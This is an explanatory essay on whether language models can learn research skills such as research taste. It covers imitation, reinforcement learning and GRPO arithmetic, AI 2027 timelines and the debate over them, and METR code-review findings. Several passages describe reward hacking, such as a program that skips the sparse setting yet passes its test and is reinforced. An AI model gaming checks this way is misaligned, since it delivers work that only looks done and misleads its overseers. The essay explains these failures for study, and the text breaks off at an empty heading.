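# Can language models be trained to do research? The shortage of reward signals and expert data

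## What research skills are and how a model could learn them

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set those weights by training the network to predict text, then adjust them further so that the model answers questions, writes programs and carries out tasks. This further training has brought quick gains in programming and mathematics. AI companies want similar gains in research, especially AI research, because a model that did it well could help build its successors.

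In research, unlike in a programming exercise, someone has to decide what is worth investigating before there is anything to solve, and it may take months to tell whether that choice was sound. People disagree about how much this hinders training language models to do research.

### A project from question to result

Suppose a team at an AI company finds its model too expensive to run on long documents. Much of the cost comes from attention, the part of the network that compares each word of a text with the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The team wonders whether the model could skip most of them and still perform well. This technique is called sparse attention.

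The team is fictitious, but its task is an ordinary one. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) gave eight AI researchers a description of a very similar task: replace the attention in an existing code base with sparse attention, train the altered model a little further, and measure its performance. One of the researchers had spent at least a month on variants of it.

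The team guesses that, when processing a word, the model mostly needs to attend to nearby words, plus a few distant ones such as headings. An engineer rewrites the attention code to work this way. She starts with the weights of a small existing model, trains the altered version for a few hours, and then tests both models on the same questions about long reports. The altered model is much faster, but it fails whenever the answer depends on combining details from distant pages, such as a remark on page 3 and a figure on page 90.

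The team can't yet draw a conclusion from this result. The new pattern may throw away comparisons that the model needs, a few hours of training may have been too few for the network to adapt, or the code may have a mistake in it. One of Owen's interviewees raised this last worry about AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps with software tools). When an agent tries a method and reports that it failed, the interviewee asked, should the researcher give up on the method or suspect the agent's code? The team could check the code on a case with a known answer, train for longer, widen the neighbourhood, or let the network learn which comparisons to keep, but it has computing time for only two of these this week.

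*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, sketches a typical month at such a company, where computing time is short because one big training run takes most of it and the teams divide up the rest. The teams test their ideas at small scale, debug them, run larger trials of the promising ones, and finally build those that still work into the big run. Sparse attention may get that far, but it will more probably be dropped along the way.

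### Implementation and taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment implementation, which means coding, running and monitoring an experiment, and experiment selection, which means thinking of experiments, deciding which should come first, and working out what their results imply. Researchers usually call skill at selection "research taste". In the example, the engineer who rewrites the attention code and notices at midnight that the run has crashed is doing implementation. The guess about neighbours and landmarks and the choice of two tests out of four are matters of taste.

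Others divide research in much the same place. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah, who has led research on the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes taste from technique, which he compares to a chemist's handling of vials and pipettes. Jason Wei's essay *Practicing AI research* separates choosing ideas from designing and running experiments, and adds two skills that the sparse-attention team has not needed yet, writing the paper and getting the work to have an impact. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) makes the finest division, listing over sixty tasks in six categories. It splits a task wherever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. Epoch AI also hopes that companies will sort their own use of AI into classes such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next".

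The word "taste" covers decisions of very different sizes. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. In *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on AI 2027, it means picking experiments that turn out to be useful. The team chose a problem when it decided to work on attention rather than better training data. Nobody will know whether that choice was right until the idea has been tested in larger trials, and even then nobody will know what the other project would have yielded. Checking the code before widening the neighbourhood is a choice of the next experiment, and the team may learn by Friday whether it was sensible. A person or a model can be good at one kind of choice and poor at the other, so a test of one ability is weak evidence about the other.

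The researchers Owen interviewed described planning as quick and said that coding and debugging took up most of their time, even after they had become senior. Taste can still matter a lot. Suppose a project succeeds only if a researcher gets five decisions in a row right, and that those decisions together might take an afternoon. A researcher with a 90% chance of getting each decision right will get all five right about 59% of the time, while one with a 70% chance will do so about 17% of the time.

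### Learning by imitation

A model can learn a skill by copying people who have it. Most of the copying happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text from the words before it. To predict the next line of a program well, it has to learn a good deal about programming. Developers then often fine-tune the model to reproduce answers that experts wrote to particular requests. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens this fine-tuning to behaviour cloning, an older method in which a machine learns from an expert's demonstrations without receiving a score.

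Imitation needs examples of the skill in use. For the attention code they are plentiful, because programmers have published many versions of attention, and the text of a program is what the model has to produce. The team's decisions leave much less of a record. If sparse attention works, the team will publish the version that worked, with a tidy account of why one might have expected it to. It will probably not mention the week it spent on a wrong theory about page 90, or why it abandoned that theory. A model can learn from such papers what a finished argument looks like. To learn how the team got there, it would need a research trace, a record of the work that includes the decisions, the failed attempts and the changes of direction.

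Even in implementation, some of this knowledge is never written down. Olah says in the interview that programmers working side by side pass on a lot of technique that they find hard to communicate any other way. But Daniel Paleka's essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that people implement experiments by typing at a keyboard, so a company can record what its own researchers type and train a model to do the same. The keystrokes would show that the engineer checked her code before she widened the neighbourhood, but not why she did so.

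### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not require demonstrations. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. An attempt includes everything the model does from reading the request to producing its final output. If the task is to write the sparse-attention code, the reward might be 1 for a program that works and 0 for one that does not.

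Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scores instead of examples, so the score must be practical to compute many times. The model's attempts must also differ in quality. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

The most convenient scores are verifiable rewards, which a program can compute reliably from the output. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about this kind of training, gives as examples a unit test (a small program that checks whether a piece of code works) and an exact match with a known answer. The engineer's code allows such a check, because the new attention should give the same output as the old attention when it is set to keep every comparison. A computer can run this check in seconds, for thousands of attempts, without an expert.

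No such check exists for the decision to work on sparse attention. The company wants that decision to lead to a real advance, which a unit test can't detect. It can fall back on a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that it rewards in place of the research value it wants. Two possible proxies are the altered model's score on the questions about long reports and the number of citations that the paper collects.

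Proxies invite reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without serving the score's purpose. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a model is being trained to design attention patterns, and most of the answers in the question set happen to be on the last page of each report. The model may then find a pattern that ignores every other page, which raises its score but is useless as a design. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. By this definition, a crude proxy is harmless so long as training that raises it does not damage what it stands for. Citations are a crude proxy, but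 that alone does not show whether they would pass this test.

A good score can still be hard to learn from, because it usually arrives only once, at the end. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the many decisions in an attempt caused its success or failure. Zhang (2026) notes in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* that an agent's attempt may run from ten to more than a hundred turns. If the training procedure spreads the final score evenly over all of them, a wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it. Suppose a model runs the whole sparse-attention project by itself and ends with a slow, inaccurate network. The cause may be a typing error on the second day or the choice of problem on the first. The model should learn different lessons from these two mistakes, but a single low score doesn't distinguish between them.

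### Learning from other skills

Transfer is improvement on one skill that comes from training on others. A model with long practice at debugging may have learned to change one thing at a time and to check its own code for errors before doubting the theory. Those habits would help when the altered network fails on page 90, even if nobody had trained the model to interpret experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a reason to expect many engineering skills to transfer to research. A great engineer and a great scientist may share the same general abilities, such as noticing that they are stuck and making plans, and differ mainly in what they know. Language models already know a great deal. But it is hard to see which debugging habit would lead a model to work on attention rather than training data. Engineering skills may well help a model choose its next experiment long before they help it choose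 a research problem.

Transfer is attractive because it needs neither examples of research taste nor a score for it during training. It works only if the skills overlap enough, and no one can be sure in advance that they do. Checking whether transfer has happened still requires measuring taste, but only on enough cases for a test, far fewer than RL, which would need a score for every attempt.

### What is in question

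Paleka lists implementation tasks ranging from turning instructions into code to flagging when a run goes wrong, and for each he sees clear ways to produce many scored examples or human actions for a model to copy. The quality of an idea, by contrast, shows only in sparse outcomes long after someone has had it. Baig, Joren and Benton, who built a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, count proposing and evaluating research ideas among the tasks that are hard to verify, and argue that automating safety research will require teaching models to do both.

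Research taste has no score that is both reliable and easy to obtain, and few records show experts using it. Can a model still learn it to an expert's standard by imitating records that exist or can be made, by RL on an imperfect score, or by transfer from skills that are easier to train?

People who argue about whether models can learn research taste often confuse "no" with "not as fast as coding". Research taste can be learned, since people learn it from very little feedback. Olah estimates that researchers find out whether their own ideas were good only a few times a year, because properly testing an idea often takes months. He suggests having a mentor rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. The ratings are less reliable than results, but he expects exercises like this to provide orders of magnitude more feedback. If the only problem is that feedback on research taste is expensive and noisy,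 models will improve at it with more money and time, though they will remain better at coding.

The stronger claim is that present methods would level off however much a company spent on them. That could happen if the available scores and records did not contain the information that separates a good research decision from a merely plausible one, or if the methods needed far more examples than research will ever supply. People would then have to invent a new training method. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar distinction when they ask whether the gap between coding and research is an engineering problem, which calls for new training tasks, or a scientific one. They expect people to overcome even a scientific problem in years, not decades.

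The stronger claim is harder to sustain than it looks, because many coding tasks have no clean score either, as Kokotajlo and Lifland observe. One example is writing secure code that does what the scientist in charge intended. If models can learn to do that from tests that check only part of it, a partial score may be enough for research too. Better coding would also speed up feedback. If a model writes the attention code in minutes, the team learns sooner whether its idea worked, and each month produces more results to learn from. The gain is limited because the experiments still need time on the company's chips. It is smallest for choosing problems, because the team can't judge that choice until the largest trials finish.

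## The step from coding to research in AI 2027, and the dispute over it

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding in March 2027 and the rest of its research by August. By December the systems far outperform people at every kind of mental work. The story has two endings, and in the one its authors thought more likely, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030.

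How fast the story moves after March depends on how soon AIs that can write any code also learn to decide what is worth coding. In their takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland treat this as the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of a researcher's job, including research taste.

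AI 2027 first estimates how long the step would take if people had to make it with a fixed supply of chips and no help from the superhuman coder. It then estimates how much AI help speeds up research and shortens this "human-only" time accordingly.

### What a superhuman coder might lack

The human-only time depends on what is still missing when the coder arrives. One candidate is training environments, which are sets of tasks that come with a way of scoring attempts at them. Kokotajlo and Lifland give these odds:

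| What the superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Training environments that need no more computing power than the coder's did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Training environments that need more computing power | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

The coder might already have the skills that research requires, because practice at coding might transfer to research and people are bad at guessing which skills machines will find hard. Otherwise the company may have to build environments that teach research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest putting the model in charge of a team of superhuman coders and asking it to replicate a paper, beat the best published result, or predict how an experiment will turn out. A model whose training data stopped six months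 ago could try to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. Such tasks may cost no more to run than those used to train the coder. But if the model can learn research only from big projects, each taking a large team of agents years of subjective time, the company will need more efficient algorithms before it can afford the training.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then raise the main difficulty themselves, which is that ground truth, meaning correct answers to score attempts against, is very hard to get for tasks like these. They write that this could be a "huge conceptual blocker". It is less of a problem for predicting experimental results, which anyone can check once the experiment has run, than for judging whether a six-month-old idea was a promising breakthrough, which is still largely a matter of opinion.

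Much coding lacks a clean score too, so they hope that whatever method taught the coder will also teach research "with a bit of extra tinkering". If it doesn't, they count the problem as a scientific one. Needing too many examples could also be a scientific problem. Perhaps a coder can be trained with a method that uses enormous numbers of examples, while a researcher has to learn from a few.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think people would solve such a problem in years, not decades, because AI research got past many similar barriers in the past decade. Their example is the progress from AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, to EfficientZero, which learned video games from far less play. But both systems learned from an exact score, either the result of a game or the points on a screen. The example is therefore good evidence that people can make learning more efficient within years,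 but poor evidence about learning without a reliable score.

They also argue that most barriers that could prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder, which the forecast assumes already exists. This is persuasive for a general weakness, such as an inability to carry out long plans, but less so for a shortage of reward signals, since a company might reach superhuman coding precisely because so much code is easy to check.

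### From human-only years to calendar time

Let H be the human-only time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make research on AI software 5 times faster, that a superhuman AI researcher would make it 25 times faster, and that the speed-up would grow exponentially between the two. When a fraction p of the step is complete, the speed-up is then 5 × 5^p. The next small piece of the step, dp, would take people H dp years on their own, but takes H dp / (5 × 5^p) years with AI help. Adding up the pieces from p = 0 to p = 1 gives:

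calendar time = H × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.1 × H

Four human-only years shrink to about 0.4 calendar years, or five months, and 20 human-only years shrink to about 2.

This simplifies what Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Their simulation drew H from a range of values, including the 15% chance of no gap, and gave a median of 0.3 years, with a 10% chance of more than 0.95 years. They also consulted four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who expected a slower step, with a combined median of 0.55 years and a range of up to 2.1 years.

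The formula assumes that research speeds up steadily, which may not happen if the obstacle is scientific. An AI coder without research taste might leave research at 5 times the human pace until somebody found the missing idea. Work that would take humans alone five years would then take one year instead of six months.

The speed-ups of 5 and 25 are rough guesses too. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, while experiments still have to run on the same chips. Fast coders would let the company give all its chips to one team at a time, which they think makes research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Running smaller experiments would multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, and so would catching bugs before they waste a run. More elaborate experiments would raise the total slightly, and the blind spots that identical AIs share would lower it slightly. The product is 5.8,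 which they adjust to 5 to allow for factors they might have left out. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought far too high, so they relied instead on two estimates from small surveys, 26 and 24. They acknowledge that the implausible 417 is a reason to suspect that the 5 is too high as well.

H is the least certain number. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard even to know how to ask about human-only years. He said that some of the figures came from Kokotajlo's ideas and that he had roughly extrapolated the others from those.

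### Lambert's objection and Greenblatt's reply

In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Tülu 3 language models, explained why he did not expect AI 2027 to come true. He argues that the AIs that have most exceeded people trained in environments that contained nothing but the task, as AlphaGo did with Go. AI research is not a closed system like this, and only a few parts of it are simple to verify, such as reducing a model's prediction error or increasing the amount of text the chips process per hour. Lambert doesn't think those parts limit progress.

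Lambert describes the rest as messy. Researchers explore data, build intuitions, and sometimes launch a big training run on little more than a feeling. AIs, by contrast, are heading towards rapid trial and error on narrow signals such as benchmark scores. Lambert accepts that this makes models somewhat better, but he doesn't believe it produces the kind of idea that led to GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how much sheer size could achieve. He thinks more training on coding problems is as likely to narrow a model's abilities as to give it scientific perspective.

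One of his examples comes from building Tülu 3, when his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that incremental optimisation could not have reached. The example only partly supports him. The team recognised its luck because scores went up, so a program that tried thousands of data sets and tracked the same scores might have found it too. But the program would have needed either a great deal of computing power or research taste, meaning some sense of which data sets to try.

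Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments that he thought Lambert's criticism partly misread the forecast. AI 2027 claims that automated coding alone makes research 5 times faster, not 25, and that anything much higher needs AIs that match the best researchers at the whole job, including its messy parts. The forecast already allows several years of human-only research to get there.

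Greenblatt offered two hopes for how AIs could learn the messy parts. The first was to extend what people can check. A company can measure whether an AI's insight improved a model's performance, at least at small scale, and use that as a reward. It can also train models to forecast the results of training runs. The second hope was generalisation. He argued that present models learned many of their abilities from training on fairly different tasks, and he expected this to continue.

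These proposals answer Lambert to different degrees. Forecasts of training runs can be checked against actual results, and making them exercises judgement about experiments, which is close to what he says is missing. Rewarding small improvements is open to his original complaint, because improvement in performance is a narrow signal. A model could become excellent at finding small gains without proposing anything like GPT-3. Greenblatt said only that such training "might transfer" to larger scales.

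He put the human-only time at 3 to 10 years rather than something like 30. His main reason was that the field went from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current boom, to GPT-4 in about ten years, and the step from coder to researcher feels much smaller to him. Much of that progress came from bigger computers, as he acknowledged, but the human-only time assumes that computing power stays fixed.

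Both men made concessions. Greenblatt agreed that nobody had a solid basis for the human-only figure, and called it "a big unknown" whether RL can teach AIs to be good scientists. He also thought AI 2027 was too optimistic about coders, and expected a speed-up from them closer to 3 than 5. Lambert had written in the essay that AI research would get easier and faster, and that superhuman coding might sustain a few more years of rapid progress. He told Greenblatt that forecasting was not his strength. He agreed with the range of 3 to 10 years, but not "for tasks like AI research", which left Greenblatt unsure what Lambert was agreeing to.

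Despite these concessions, Lambert still did not think the gains models were making improved their scientific reasoning or intuition. Greenblatt recognised this main point of Lambert's as a possible crux, because if current work made no progress on large parts of the problem, and a focused effort couldn't either, AI development would get stuck however fast the coding went.

How long the step takes in calendar time depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research. If the speed-up grows from 3 times, Greenblatt's lower figure for coders, to 25 times, his 3 to 10 years of human-only work take about 0.4 to 1.4 calendar years. Even the 30 years he thought too long would take only about four calendar years. Making the step much harder therefore delays the AI 2027 scenario by a few years, if the large speed-ups are real. Lambert doubted those as well, because he thought faster research came from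 computing power and not from abler researchers. If AI help only doubled the pace, 10 years of human-only work would take 5 calendar years.

### Research taste as a number

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, replaced the forecast with the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model starts from a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's human coders but need not be 30 times faster or more numerous than them. The next milestone is still the superhuman AI researcher, which an AI reaches when its research taste matches the top human researcher's.

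The model represents taste as a multiplier on experiments, so a team with twice the taste gets twice as much research out of the same experiments. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. This ratio is close to the estimates that Kokotajlo and Lifland had collected for AI 2027 from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that differences in taste alone would make a company staffed only by its best researchers progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed only by its median researchers.

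An AI's taste depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by gains in software efficiency. Each tenfold increase in effective compute moves the AI up the human scale by a fixed number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies its taste by about 1.5. As AIs improve, they replace the weakest human researchers first and then the stronger ones.

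Expressing research taste as a number lets the modellers test whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate once AIs do all the research. AIs with better taste improve the software faster, and better software produces AIs with still better taste. But each improvement takes more research than the last, because the easy ideas are found first. With Lifland's median settings, this growing difficulty outweighs the gains from better taste, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get faster.

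These results depend heavily on how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. The modellers had no direct measurements of this, so they looked at how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other metrics. This method may overestimate the speed of progress, because a skill can enter such a data set only if someone has found a way to score it, and companies find those skills easiest to train. If research taste improves slowly because there is no good way to score it, the history of other skills will make it look easier to improve than it is.

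The earlier forecast gave a 30% probability to a scientific obstacle. The new model has no equivalent and only varies how steeply taste rises. It also assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms. Lifland thought data might be scarcer than that, which was one of his reasons for moving his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. He adjusted towards faster progress for the period after automated coding, reasoning that AIs would also speed up chip production and that companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

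One reader raised a more basic objection in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model treats taste as a general ability that rises with effective compute, but the reader argued that taste is a set of learned hunches about which experiments will be informative. People acquire those hunches by running experiments or by learning from others who have. The hunches also go out of date as new discoveries lead researchers into areas where old experience is a poor guide. Reading every textbook would give an AI a good start but would not keep its taste current.

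If this is right, very fast progress would partly slow itself down. An AI that advanced its field by a decade in one year would need a decade's worth of new experience in that year, and the experiments that provide it have to run on a limited number of chips. The model captures some of this indirectly, because part of the growth in effective compute comes from better software, which requires research and therefore experiments. But it doesn't make an AI's taste depend on how many experiments the AI has learned from, or let that taste decline as the field changes.

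The model implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median human would have research ideas about 50 times better. Another reader, who had discussed the model with Lifland, said he had no idea whether that was true. He also suggested that coding and research taste might be two ends of a continuous range from small tasks to large ones. That would support Kokotajlo and Lifland's hope that skill transfers from coding to research, since an AI would acquire taste as it progressed to larger coding projects.

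In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added further ways of forecasting when AIs will automate coding, and their dates became slightly earlier again. These changes bring forward the start of the step from coding to research but do not by themselves shorten it.

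Lifland discussed how long the step would take in an AXRP interview released in August 2026, although his remarks about recent models suggest that he recorded it months earlier. He said that in the new model, unlimited coding labour would speed up software research by perhaps 15 times. The speedup would be limited because the company would still have a fixed supply of chips and would be no better at choosing experiments. He therefore expected any very fast acceleration to come mostly from research taste, and hoped for better measurements of how quickly it improves. His median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, but he thought there was about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more.

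## Why training moved fast in coding and mathematics

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Lambert disagree about how soon models will learn to do research, but all expect models to keep getting better at coding. Coding and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check within seconds whether an attempt succeeded. The best-known method of learning from such checks is simple enough to work through by hand, and the arithmetic shows what a task must provide before a model can learn from it.

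### One round of training

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The company later used it to train the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Several variants now exist, but Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, still call GRPO the workhorse of training on verifiable rewards.

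Suppose the model writes the sparse-attention code from the earlier example eight times. The versions differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. A program compares each version's output with the old attention's output and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose two of the eight versions pass.

The training procedure then compares each reward with the group's average. This gives the attempt's advantage:

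A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the standard deviation measures how much rewards vary within the group. With two passes out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

Finally, the procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the passing versions slightly more likely and the failing ones slightly less likely. Two other terms in the formula keep the model from changing too abruptly. One limits how much a single round can gain from shifting the probability of any output, and the other pulls the model back towards an earlier version. The model then moves on to other tasks.

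An older method, PPO, uses a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model should expect to do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing power. The comparison also makes rare results count for more. A pass on a task that the model nearly always fails gets a large positive advantage, while a pass on an easy task gets hardly any. Bay and Yearick prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the strength of the push from the failing attempts towards the passing ones equals the group's standard deviation. For groups of eight this gives:

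| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

In its basic form, GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage. This crude answer to the credit assignment problem works only over thousands of attempts, because helpful lines appear more often in programs that pass and harmful ones in programs that fail. The errors in credit then gradually cancel out.

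### What a task must offer

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all pass, because every reward equals the average. If the model solves a task with probability p, G attempts all pass or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, a model that solves a task 5% of the time learns nothing from about two thirds of its groups. At a 1% success rate, that share rises to 92%.

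Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce that to 17% but require eight times as many attempts. Some developers discard groups whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does. Every remaining group then provides a signal, but generating the discarded attempts still uses compute.

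Even a perfect check cannot train a model on a task that it never solves. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested AI models on 68 open problems in mathematics and required proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. It would be hard to design a more reliable reward, yet GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 3%. On almost all of these problems, every attempt in a group would have scored zero.

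The first successes must come from outside RL, usually from pretraining. DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including much mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this exposure with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could then select the good ones.

Large-scale RL also requires many tasks and quick checks. To train R1-Zero, the version that learned by RL alone, DeepSeek used 32 questions at each step, with 16 attempts at each question, for 10,400 steps. That comes to about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 different questions. A program checked the attempts by comparing final answers with known ones in mathematics and by running code on prepared test cases for programming contests. At ten minutes per attempt, an expert would have needed more than 400 working years to mark them all.

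Slow evaluation limited training even within coding. DeepSeek made little use of RL for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took a long time, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model. Attempts at research can take far longer.

The last requirement is a check that is hard to fool. GRPO can use any number as a reward, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it with rubric scores. But for mathematics and coding, DeepSeek avoided scores from a neural network because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long training. It concluded that RL needs hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power to bring out a model's reasoning, and it left tasks without a reliable verifier as an open problem.

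### How quickly scores rose

R1-Zero is good evidence of what RL itself can add, because the same model was tested before and after this training. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches.

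Deciding when to abandon an approach takes judgement, and no one scored that decision directly. The model improved at it because good decisions made a correct final answer slightly more likely. This is an encouraging precedent for training research taste, but the improvement took millions of attempts, each with quick and reliable feedback.

Scores have recently risen sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version in September 2026. Between those dates, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

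The first and last of these scores are not strictly comparable. Digital Applied (2026), an industry blog, reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed twelve, together over 40% of the benchmark, and that scores then rose across the board. But even if every fault had made a correct answer count as wrong, a model that scored 5% on the old version would have scored only about 9% on the problems without faults, so the correction explains little of the rise in scores.

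OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld and only 25% of those that OpenAI could see, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained it on the answers.

RL accounts for only part of this progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining as well as on RL. Models also have tools to help them on these tests. In one of Epoch AI's evaluations, they could search the web and run code. Better training data and more computing power contribute too, and nobody outside the companies can separate the effects.

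### What a wrong check does to the model

A check can make two kinds of mistake. One is a false negative, in which it fails a correct attempt. Suppose one of the two good versions of the attention code adds its numbers in a different order, so the last decimal place differs, and the test requires an exact match. That version's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and training makes the model less likely to write a correct program. If the test also fails the other good version, every attempt in the group gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the task.

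A false positive is an attempt that passes without doing what the task was for. The test of the attention code compares outputs only when the new attention is set to keep every comparison. A program that ignores the setting and always runs the old attention would pass, although it saves nothing. If one of the six bad versions does this, the group has three passes instead of two, and that version's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the same as the two good versions.

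If all the honest attempts failed on a harder task, the useless program would be the only one to pass, and it would get an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The model would then use the trick more often in later rounds. Once all eight attempts used it, every reward would be 1 and every advantage would be zero, so further training on that task would not lead the model away from the trick.

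Random mistakes in a check do much less harm than mistakes with a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern. If a check fails 10% of good attempts and passes 10% of bad ones at random, a good attempt earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so the model needs somewhat more attempts to learn the same thing.

### Code that passes and code that people would accept

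Passing a test may also mean less than it appears to. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects.

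Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules or had similar faults, and one did not do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for a whole task. The sample is tiny, the projects have unusually high standards, and METR had not tried hard to improve the agent's performance.

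A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Four people who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code, mixed with human-written code that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which was which. They approved only 68% of the human-written code. After adjusting for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests.

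The reviewers rejected some of the AI code for poor style, but they rejected other code because it broke other parts of the project or did not fix the problem. The models had one try and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work.

Such a gap could easily arise under GRPO. If the reward depends only on the tests, a clear, well-documented program and an unreadable one get the same advantage when both pass, so training doesn't favor the clear one. Even so, METR found that most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. Either code quality improved along with the ability to pass tests, or Anthropic trained for it in some other way. The first explanation would be good news for anyone who hopes to teach research taste indirectly, but METR's data can't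 distinguish between the two.

### Faulty tests

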